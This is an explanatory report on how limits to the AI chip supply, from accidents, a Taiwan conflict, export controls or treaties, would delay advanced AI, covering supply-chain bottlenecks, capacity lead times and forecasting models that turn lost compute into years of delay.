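# How limits on the chip supply would change the arrival of advanced AI

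## What is being estimated when someone says a chip restriction would delay AI?

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind neural networks, chiefly multiplying large arrays of numbers in parallel. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general systems of their day, run hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres. Because a few firms in a few countries make the chips, governments and researchers have asked what would happen to AI if an earthquake, a war over Taiwan, an export ban or an agreement between states reduced the supply.

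The estimate is usually a length of time, such as how many years a blockade would delay advanced AI or how many months an export ban has set a country back. Any such figure is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happens with an intervention to what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both, so at least one side of the comparison comes from a model.

### What the chips do

AI researchers use "compute" to mean computing power. They measure the size of a job, such as training a model, in total floating-point operations (FLOP), and the capacity of hardware in operations per second (FLOP/s). A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and a million would perform 10²⁷ in the same time. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, counts them in H100-equivalents in its database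 *AI Chip Sales*.

Developers use the chips for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal settings using large amounts of data. Experiments, most of them much smaller, show which methods are worth a full training run. Inference means running a finished model for users.

The final training run of a released model uses a small part of a developer's compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at another, MiniMax. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. These shares exclude the compute used to serve users, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025,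 with R&D using the other half. If the 2024 share still held, final runs took roughly a twentieth of the company's compute. A developer that loses a third of its chips can therefore still train its next model at full size by cutting experiments or limiting customers' use. Progress may slow one model later, because the developer lacked the compute to test new methods.

### From silicon to data centre

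*How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS, divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Design takes a year or longer, as engineers at a firm such as Nvidia turn a specification into a physical layout. The layout goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. There, lithography machines shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats this for each layer, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries many copies of the processor, called dies.

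Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in stacks that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor die and the memory into one AI chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced fabrication, uses a version called CoWoS. Server makers then mount the chips in servers, which data centre operators install with networking, power and cooling.

A shortage at any stage of this supply chain can stop every later stage. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that even a shortage of switches or optical links can delay computing capacity after the processors have arrived. Losing an input altogether is a much greater danger than paying more for it because, as Akimitsu (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence*, an upstream input makes up very little of a product's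 cost.

Because chips take months to make and install, a supply shock also takes months to reach data centres. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a further lag of about a quarter between sale and operation. If a fab stopped in January, the number of new chips starting work in data centres would first fall around August, or later if chip designers had parts in storage.

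### The chain from intervention to date

Every estimate of delay has to trace how an intervention changes the number of chips produced, how that changes the compute available to some developer, how that changes what its systems can do, and how that changes the date at which they reach a milestone. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* made an earlier case for linking chips to capability. It argued that useful compute is the most important factor in AI progress and, tentatively, that it also drives much of the improvement in algorithms.

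A small example shows how much hangs on each link. Suppose the world holds 20 million H100-equivalents, about what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and would treble that stock in a year, as it did in 2025. An accident closes half of the world's packaging capacity for that year. The industry makes 20 million new units where it would have made 40 million, and the year ends with a stock of 40 million in place of 60 million. If trebling then resumes, the stock reaches 60 million about four and a half months late. Suppose also that every developer loses in proportion and that capability simply follows compute. The delay is then four and a half months. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

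| Link | Changed assumption | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention to chips | The closed plants made processor dies, and AI firms buy up wafers that phone makers would have used | None |
| Chips to compute | The forecaster forgets the chips already in service and halves all compute | 7½ months |
| Compute to developer | The leading developer outbids others and keeps every chip it had planned for | None for that developer |
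| Compute to capability | Methods improve threefold a year whatever happens to chips | 2 months |
| Capability to date | After the accident the stock doubles each year instead of trebling | 7 months |

These alternatives are all plausible. Epoch AI's figures show that AI chips took only about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025, so there were many other customers to outbid. A threefold yearly improvement in methods is the low end of the range in Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, and the high end is sixtyfold. Each step in the estimate also depends on the one before it, so if a forecaster is wrong about which plants closed, a better model of capability won't correct the answer.

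### Later than what?

The baseline is the forecast path without the intervention, and the choice of baseline can change the estimated delay more than the intervention does. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Anyone who had projected the 2023 growth rate forward would now see a large "delay" that no restriction caused.

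*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. It compares a future in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 pace with one that follows the company's own spending projections, which flatten after about 2028. It projects that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029 in the first future and in 2033 in the second. At an 80% success rate, the gap is seven years. Neither future includes a war or a ban. A forecaster who measured the effect of a blockade against the first future would therefore attribute to the blockade years of delay that slower spending had already produced.

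The exercise assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms at a runaway pace without more chips. Spending plans have also changed since then, and OpenAI's president has testified to about $50 billion for compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. The exercise does specify what a counterfactual estimate needs: a checkable milestone, two dated compute paths, and a rule for turning compute into capability. An estimate for a restriction also has to specify how much supply is lost, for how long, which developers lose it, and how everyone responds. Its baseline should include restrictions already in force, or it will count their effects twice.

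Getting the paths right requires separating the installed stock, meaning all the chips already made and still usable, from yearly production. When the stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If production stopped completely, existing chips would keep running, but after one year the stock would be a third of what it would have been with continued tripling, and after two years a ninth. Epoch AI judges that retirements hardly affect the total at present because new chips so outnumber old ones, but retirements would begin to matter during a long halt, since AI chips last only several years. Because chips age quickly while a fab can keep producing them for many years, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), focuses more on manufacturing capacity than on chip sales.

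### Delay for whom

"Delay" can mean two things. Global delay is how much later the first system anywhere reaches a milestone, compared with the baseline. Relative delay is the extra time by which one country or developer trails another. Governments often want relative delay. For example, an article in Lawfare suggests that Beijing could look for ways to slow American AI, just as Washington has tried to slow China's.

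A restriction can delay one country's developers by much more than it delays the first arrival of advanced AI anywhere. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a restriction delays only Chinese developers by a year, the gap widens to 19 months and the global delay is zero. If a shock instead delays only American developers by two years, Chinese developers reach advanced AI first, seven months after American developers would have, so the global delay is seven months.

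That ceiling assumes that the follower's progress does not depend on the leader's, which is doubtful. Denain and Wu list ways lagging companies learn from the frontier, and cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. If the leader stalls, a follower that has been copying it may slow down too.

Prevention, unlike either kind of delay, means that the milestone stays out of reach for as long as the restriction holds. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes, as one form of slowing, halting some kinds of work until people are highly confident that they are safe, which for some systems could mean never. Limits on chips may not be enough to achieve that. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap on training compute, even one below the amounts in common use, because data and algorithms would still get better.

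### What could cut the supply

Accidents are the simplest case. An earthquake, fire or contamination shuts a plant for weeks or months, and everyone involved wants it running again. A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop several stages of production at once, with no agreed date for restarting them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and calls for proper modelling of how a conflict would affect AI.

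Export controls change who may buy chips but, at least at first, have little effect on total production. Chips that one country cannot buy go to other buyers, so the natural thing to look for is a delay in that country relative to others. An agreement to limit production would hold down the number of new chips made. The draft treaty suggests that monitoring could begin with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), processor dies, packaging and the most advanced lithography machines.

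A training cap restricts how chips are used and can leave the chips where they are. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates caps on the total operations in a training run from caps on the hardware that one actor may use. Proposals vary widely in strictness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals whose outright prohibitions start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A thousand H100s would reach the lower threshold in 39 days, while reaching the upper one in the same time would take a million. Because final training runs are such a small part of development, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute, with the limit on single runs as a backstop.

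### When it happens, how long it lasts and who loses

A given loss of chips delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the loss comes a few months before a milestone, the developer probably has the necessary chips installed already, and the date does not move. Whitfill and colleagues find longer delays for longer tasks and higher success rates, because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slow growth.

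The effect of a restriction's length depends partly on what happens after it ends. In the packaging example, suppose the plants reopen after the lost year and production returns to its original schedule, adding 120 million units in the second year. The stock is then 160 million, compared with a baseline of 180 million, and the delay has shrunk from four and a half months to less than six weeks. If the equipment is gone and growth has to start again from the lower level, the delay remains four and a half months. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out the dispute over how far progress can catch up once a restriction ends.

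Who loses chips in a shortage depends on its cause. After an accident, chips go to the highest bidders, so the richest buyers are the last to run short. Under an export ban, the law determines who can buy chips, and money helps restricted buyers only if they are prepared to smuggle chips or rent them abroad. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. A leading developer facing a shortage could have bought a good deal of that capacity, but the share available is shrinking. If the top two developers keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their combined share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five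 years. A shortage would then reduce the compute available for frontier AI itself, rather than for other uses such as advertising.

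## Which parts of the chip supply chain limit computing power?

An AI chip needs a processor die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and time on a packaging line, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Car makers had the same problem in 2021, when a chip shortage cost the industry an estimated $210 billion. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes vehicles worth tens of thousands of dollars standing unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. To estimate how a cut in supply would affect computing power, a forecaster therefore has to know which input was scarce before the cut.

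### The minimum rule

Suppose that in one quarter the industry has W processor wafers, H gigabytes of HBM and P units of packaging capacity, and that each finished chip takes w, h and p of them. Then

chips = min(W ÷ w, H ÷ h, P ÷ p)

where "min" means the smallest of the three numbers. The amounts per chip include waste. When packaging fails, the plant has to scrap the die and the memory along with it, so a poor success rate in packaging raises the use of all three inputs.

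Suppose the industry has enough dies for 1.2 million chips, enough packaging capacity for 1.1 million, and enough memory for 1 million. It can ship only 1 million chips. If the fabs raise wafer output by a fifth, there will be dies for 1.44 million chips, but the industry will still ship 1 million and the extra dies will go into storage. A tenth more memory would raise shipments to 1.1 million. Memory beyond that would add nothing, because packaging would then limit output.

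The same rule applies to losses. An accident that ruined 15% of the wafers would still leave enough dies for 1.02 million chips and would not reduce output, while losing 15% of the memory would reduce output by 150,000 chips.

Designers can change how much of each input a chip needs, within limits. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and its older H200 carries 141, so a company short of memory could build about two H200s with the memory for one B300. Each H200 would compute less than a B300 and would need its own die and its own place on the packaging line. The supply of electricity to run the finished chips in a data centre can also limit computing power.

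### What AI chips used in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how much of each input AI chips consumed, to look for the scarce one. It covers four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) quarter by quarter. Epoch first estimates chip sales, largely from company revenue. It then shifts each sale back to when factories used the inputs, assuming a lag of ten weeks for a finished wafer, down from sixteen in its earlier work. It adds chips that were built but not sold, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20 processors that Nvidia could not ship to China after April 2025. It then multiplies the number of chips by the wafers, memory and packaging that each model requires, and divides the total for each input by world supply.

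Estimating world supply also takes some guesswork. TSMC publishes its revenue from 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, the two process generations that leading AI chips use. Epoch divides that revenue by an assumed price of $17,500 to $20,000 a wafer, then scales the result up because TSMC has roughly 90% of the market. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity figures. It measures HBM in dollars because its best source is a statement by the memory maker Micron that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

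By this accounting, the four designers took about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 66% the year before, and 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging (CoWoS). They took only about 10% of advanced logic wafers, slightly below Epoch's earlier figure of 12%. The quarterly estimates show the pressure moving from packaging to memory:

| Share of supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
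|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM, by value | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging eased because TSMC expanded its capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month during 2025. Memory tightened because new chips such as the B300 carried much more of it and because American export controls closed off the large Chinese market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the rules took effect. Epoch AI also finds that memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%.

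A high share means that AI companies had few other customers left to outbid, but it doesn't prove that capacity had run out. The remainder could be unused capacity, purchases by designers outside the four, stock held by suppliers, or error. The available outside estimates are mostly close. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 was 187,000 wafers, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000, though for Google in 2025 the two figures are 81,000 and 96,000. The annual numbers are more reliable than the quarterly ones. In a sizeable share of the simulations for the first quarter of 2025, the four designers use more packaging than existed, which suggests that some of the timing assumptions are wrong. The shift in the constraint from packaging to memory is too large to be explained by errors of this size, but the exact quarter in which it happened is less certain.

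### Wafers or memory in 2026?

Outbidding phone makers for wafers became harder in 2026. Most AI chips of 2025 used the 5-nanometre family, but Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, and Google's TPU v7 use 3-nanometre wafers, which phones also need. The 10% figure doesn't reflect the effect of this shift, because it is an average over both kinds of wafer. Epoch estimates that the world produced about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which 1.4 million were 3-nanometre. If AI chips had used only 3-nanometre wafers that year, they would have taken more than a quarter of the supply.

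Evidence from TSMC and its customers suggests that wafers are now the tightest input. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, telling investors in January 2026 that customers regard the company's silicon as the bottleneck and had asked him to solve that before anything else. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from the end of that year, partly because the company put off maintenance. It adds that Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips, reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and got none. It also cites a Broadcom executive who said in March 2026 that TSMC's limits had choked the supply chain for the year.

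In the same week, OpenAI's chief operating officer said that the bottleneck was memory. Epoch found that AI chips already used nearly all HBM by late 2025, so AI chipmakers could get little more by outbidding other buyers. Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, but a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM. Some DRAM prices rose more than sixfold in 2025. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites a projection that data centres will consume about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. The head of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

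Nvidia's contracts also suggest that memory is a limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company's commitments to buy supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory deals. But higher memory prices would also raise that total, and a large memory order does not mean that wafers are plentiful. In October, Wei still described a wide gap between supply and AI demand, according to a Taiwanese press report, 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

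Both accounts can be true, because the scarce input differs from company to company. A designer that reserved wafers early may still be waiting for memory, or the reverse. Google seems to have been short of packaging, although CNAS describes packaging supply as otherwise easing. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because of the packaging shortage. Nobody has published component shares for 2026 that would settle the question, but the answer may not matter much for estimating the effect of a disruption. If wafers and memory are both close to their limits, losing either would reduce output almost in proportion, and extra supply of one would help only until the other ran short.

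### Few suppliers, and how replaceable they are

A few companies control each of these steps, and only one makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features. The figures below come mainly from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), CNAS and CSIS.

| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker |
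| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Most HBM, and over 90% of all DRAM |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly every major AI chip |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (US) | About half of the chips sold and over 66% of computing power, late 2025 |

These market shares don't measure how much output the world would lose if a supplier stopped, or for how long. If ASML stopped delivering lithography machines tomorrow, fabs could continue making chips at close to the present rate for as long as they could keep their existing machines in repair, but they couldn't expand production. If TSMC stopped fabricating chips, the supply of new AI chips would run out within months. A later section covers that scenario.

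Existing stocks would delay the effects of a supply disruption. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at production cost, and Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of it, or roughly $16 billion, to data centre processors. Nvidia's AI chips used $13.4 billion of components in the last quarter of 2025, so the company had a little over three months' supply of materials and finished or partly finished chips. Only about two-fifths of this was finished goods, enough for perhaps six weeks of sales, and it included H200s awaiting permission for sale to China. The rest would be useful only if the later stages of production were still running.

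A second supplier is easier to find for packaging than for fabrication. Nvidia is already paying to expand packaging outside TSMC. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more for another, SPIL. The obvious alternatives for fabrication are Samsung and Intel, but Stratechery points out that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years and that the designer risks ending up with a worse product. A second fabrication site also helps less if the next step can be done in only one place. TSMC's Arizona fab makes advanced wafers, but as of early 2026 those wafers had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing.

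AI companies could still get more chips by taking over capacity that serves phones and other products, though they have already outbid other buyers for much of it. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports that high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones made up 21%. Other buyers also face high memory prices, which analysts cited by CNAS expect to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

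Paying more doesn't free up all of the remaining capacity, either. Long contracts tie up much of it, and TSMC reserves some for Apple and other customers that have long ordered steadily, even if they pay less, in case demand for AI collapses. A chip designer can also divert capacity from its own older products. When doubts about export permission held up H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia switched the TSMC capacity it had reserved for those chips to Rubin.

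### How long it takes to add supply

Once a company has used up these buffers, it has to wait for new capacity. Epoch AI has estimated the wait for different levels of investment by a single AI developer. The middle column shows the investment at which each constraint starts to matter, not the price of the item.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
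| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Renting chips is quick because they are already running in a data centre, and a cloud company may need only a few days' notice. Buying them takes longer because it involves negotiation and delivery; Meta took six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips to one cluster. Building a data centre usually takes one to two years, though the AI company xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Upgrading a fab means ordering equipment, which takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, then installing it and raising the share of working chips to an acceptable level.

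The estimate for a new fab is somewhat high because it includes permits and preparation as well as about three years of construction. Wei gives two to three years. TSMC can sometimes go faster where it has already started. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October 2026 earnings call, that TSMC plans an additional 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with volume production starting in the first half of 2028. TSMC had about 25 building projects under way at the time. Memory plants are no quicker. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, SK Hynix's new facilities are unlikely to relieve the shortage before late 2027.

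Because of these waits, the shortage of 2026 goes back to decisions manufacturers made in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT had set off a rush of spending on AI, but TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in each of those years than they had in 2022. They had reason to be careful, because customers had placed duplicate orders after the pandemic to secure enough chips, and manufacturers that built plants to meet those orders lost heavily when the demand turned out not to be real. Repeated cycles of this kind have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

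Epoch AI uses the table to forecast that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to lead times, so growth should slow as compute increases. If OpenAI kept growing at its mid-2025 rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. The forecast assumes that investors wait to see returns from one generation of compute before they pay for the next. Nvidia and its customers have since signed contracts for supplies years ahead, which weakens that assumption, but the physical delays remain.

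### How fast compute is growing, and the limits beyond chips

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, finds that new computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The data end before Nvidia recorded its first revenue from its Rubin chips, which then brought in nearly $20 billion in a single quarter.

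The 2.5-fold figure describes new chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total capacity, counting every chip sold to date, grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, somewhat less than the threefold growth of 2025. Part of the growth comes from better chips rather than more of them. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% in number and doubled in computing power.

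Total computing capacity for running AI agents grew even more, by a factor of 4.6 in a year. This measure includes raw arithmetic, but also memory and the speed of connections between chips, where Nvidia's recent designs improved most. The figure is a calculated potential, but a test with one real model on Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of the work. Epoch expects this growth to slow because the move to Rubin brings a smaller gain per chip than the last generation change did.

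Some companies are limited by electricity rather than chips. CNAS considers electricity for data centres the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern late in 2025. A cut in chip deliveries would not at first affect a company that already has more chips than it can power. Power shortages can also cause later chip shortages, because a company that expects to lack electricity orders fewer processors, which gives manufacturers less reason to expand.

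By 2026, chips had probably become a tighter limit than electricity. Wei told investors that cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead. Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that power in the United States will not be a problem, and that ASML's machines will be the main constraint by 2030. Rental prices support the view that chips are short. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, customers renewing leases on its older Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, were paying up to twice the original rate. If electricity were scarcer than chips, operators would want to replace Hoppers with newer chips that do more work per watt, and Hopper rents should be falling.

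Finance may become the tighter limit. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen by about a third each year, so spending on chips has to grow about 1.9 times a year for computing power to grow 2.5 times. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew slightly faster than that, by 110% in the year to October 2026. Three more years at 1.9 times would multiply spending almost sevenfold, and the largest buyers are already near the limit of what they can pay for from income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

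Further growth then depends on borrowing and on suppliers willing to carry risk for their customers, as Nvidia has started to do. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) describes its guarantees for a 4.25-gigawatt complex in Ohio, which OpenAI is to lease for 20 years. If OpenAI failed to pay, Nvidia could owe as much as $105 billion. Each guarantee takes effect only when a building is ready for use, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 financial year.

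## How do forecasters turn lost computing power into years of delay?

To estimate how many years a chip shortage would delay advanced AI, a forecaster needs a scale for AI ability and a rule that relates it to compute. Two published models provide both. Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only driver of progress, so when its growth halves, progress halves too. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, adds a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. The two models can give quite different delays for the same loss of chips.

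### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Both models began with time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their typical completion time as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

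METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon because an AI succeeds four times out of five only on easier tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for the best public models of May 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%, a gap of three doublings.

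METR's first measurements, in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Compute had also grown steadily over those years, and Whitfill and colleagues set out to explain the longer horizons by the growth in compute.

### From compute to time horizon

Their model uses four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | 50% time horizon, in minutes |
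| C | Compute used for training, in FLOP |
| E | Compute used for experiments, in FLOP |
| A | Algorithmic multiplier: how many times further each unit of training compute goes because of better methods |

A × C is effective compute. The model starts by assuming that time horizon depends on nothing else:

Y = F(A × C)

where F is any smooth function. Doubling the efficiency of the methods therefore does as much for the horizon as doubling the training compute.

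Next comes an assumption about where better methods come from, borrowed from economists' models of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side of the equation is the speed at which methods improve. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra progress comes from extra experiments, and β (beta) sets how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. The equation has no term for researchers. If compute for experiments limits research, adding people, or AI systems that do their work, does not speed it up.

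Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If E^λ is growing faster than A^β, the fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If A^β is growing faster, progress slows down. The growth of A therefore settles at the rate where the two keep pace:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth here means growth in logarithms, so a change from fourfold to twofold a year counts as a halving.

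The last ingredient is γ (gamma), the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth of Y is then γ times the growth of C and A together. If the developer also splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow as fast as the total, R, and the result is

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R

From 2019 to 2025, Y and R both grew at constant rates. In the model, this means γ was also constant and F is a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. As long as that remains true, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

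Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take λ ÷ β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. These values imply that the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. OpenAI's compute and the horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate, which matches the implied ratio reasonably well.

### What a slowdown does to the date

Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months, and a shortage then halves the growth of compute, so the horizon doubles every 14 months instead. A milestone six doublings away, meaning tasks 64 times as long as today's, would then take 84 months (7 years) to reach instead of 42 months (3.5 years).

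Each doubling adds 7 months of delay, so a milestone one doubling away arrives 7 months late and one six doublings away arrives 3.5 years late. If the slowdown begins only after two years, milestones due before then still arrive on time, while one due in three years arrives a year late and one due in six years arrives four years late.

To apply the rule to OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed the company's R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used the company's spending projections, which end in 2030, and assumed growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep increasing as it had since 2018.

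On this path, AI's ability to do week-long tasks at 50% reliability is delayed by two years. For month-long tasks, the delay is four years at 50% reliability and seven at 80%. Each doubling of difficulty therefore adds about a year. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, which is two doublings, and the delay grows by two years. Going from 50% to 80% reliability is equivalent to roughly three more doublings and adds three years.

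The proportional rule is a shortcut, however, and it works badly if compute suddenly stops growing. It describes the rate at which algorithmic progress settles after the growth of compute changes. Settling takes months when compute is growing fast and longer when it isn't. If compute stopped growing altogether, the rule would imply no growth in the horizon. The equation behind it would still imply some growth, because a fixed supply of chips allows a fixed number of experiments each year.

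If β is 1, an illustrative value, and algorithmic progress starts at 3.5-fold a year, a freeze would slow progress severely but not stop it. Methods would improve about 2.3-fold in the first year and 3.5-fold over two years, instead of 12-fold without the freeze. The horizon would grow about 1.8-fold over those two years, compared with almost 11-fold on the seven-month trend.

### Does the evidence show that compute causes the progress?

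Two things that grow steadily over the same years will always look proportional, even if they are unrelated, so Whitfill and colleagues looked for cases in which compute varied while the methods stayed the same. They used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that its developer trained in nearly the same way, so a difference in ability between a small model and a large one in the same family should come from compute.

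They estimated time horizons for the Qwen models from scores on standard benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for every family and benchmark. A common slope explained most of the variation across the 30 data points, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit.

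The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text. The ratio of text to model size therefore varied, and some sizes used their compute less efficiently than others. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced equally good predictions of text, R² rose to 0.949.

This is decent support for a power law over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, though it comes from only two model families, both released in 2024. A curve that bends downward fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. If each increase in compute brings a smaller gain, as this curve implies, reaching a given milestone takes more compute, and more of it has to come from the period of slow growth. The delay for week-long tasks then rises from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues treat their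 main results as a lower bound if returns are diminishing and an upper bound if returns are increasing.

The test does not bear on the second equation. Holding methods fixed can show that more training compute improves an AI model, but not that methods improve more slowly when experiments are scarce. The only evidence offered for that is that the two trends rose over the same period. Staff numbers also grew then, by about 1.6 times a year at OpenAI, and any input that grew steadily would fit equally well.

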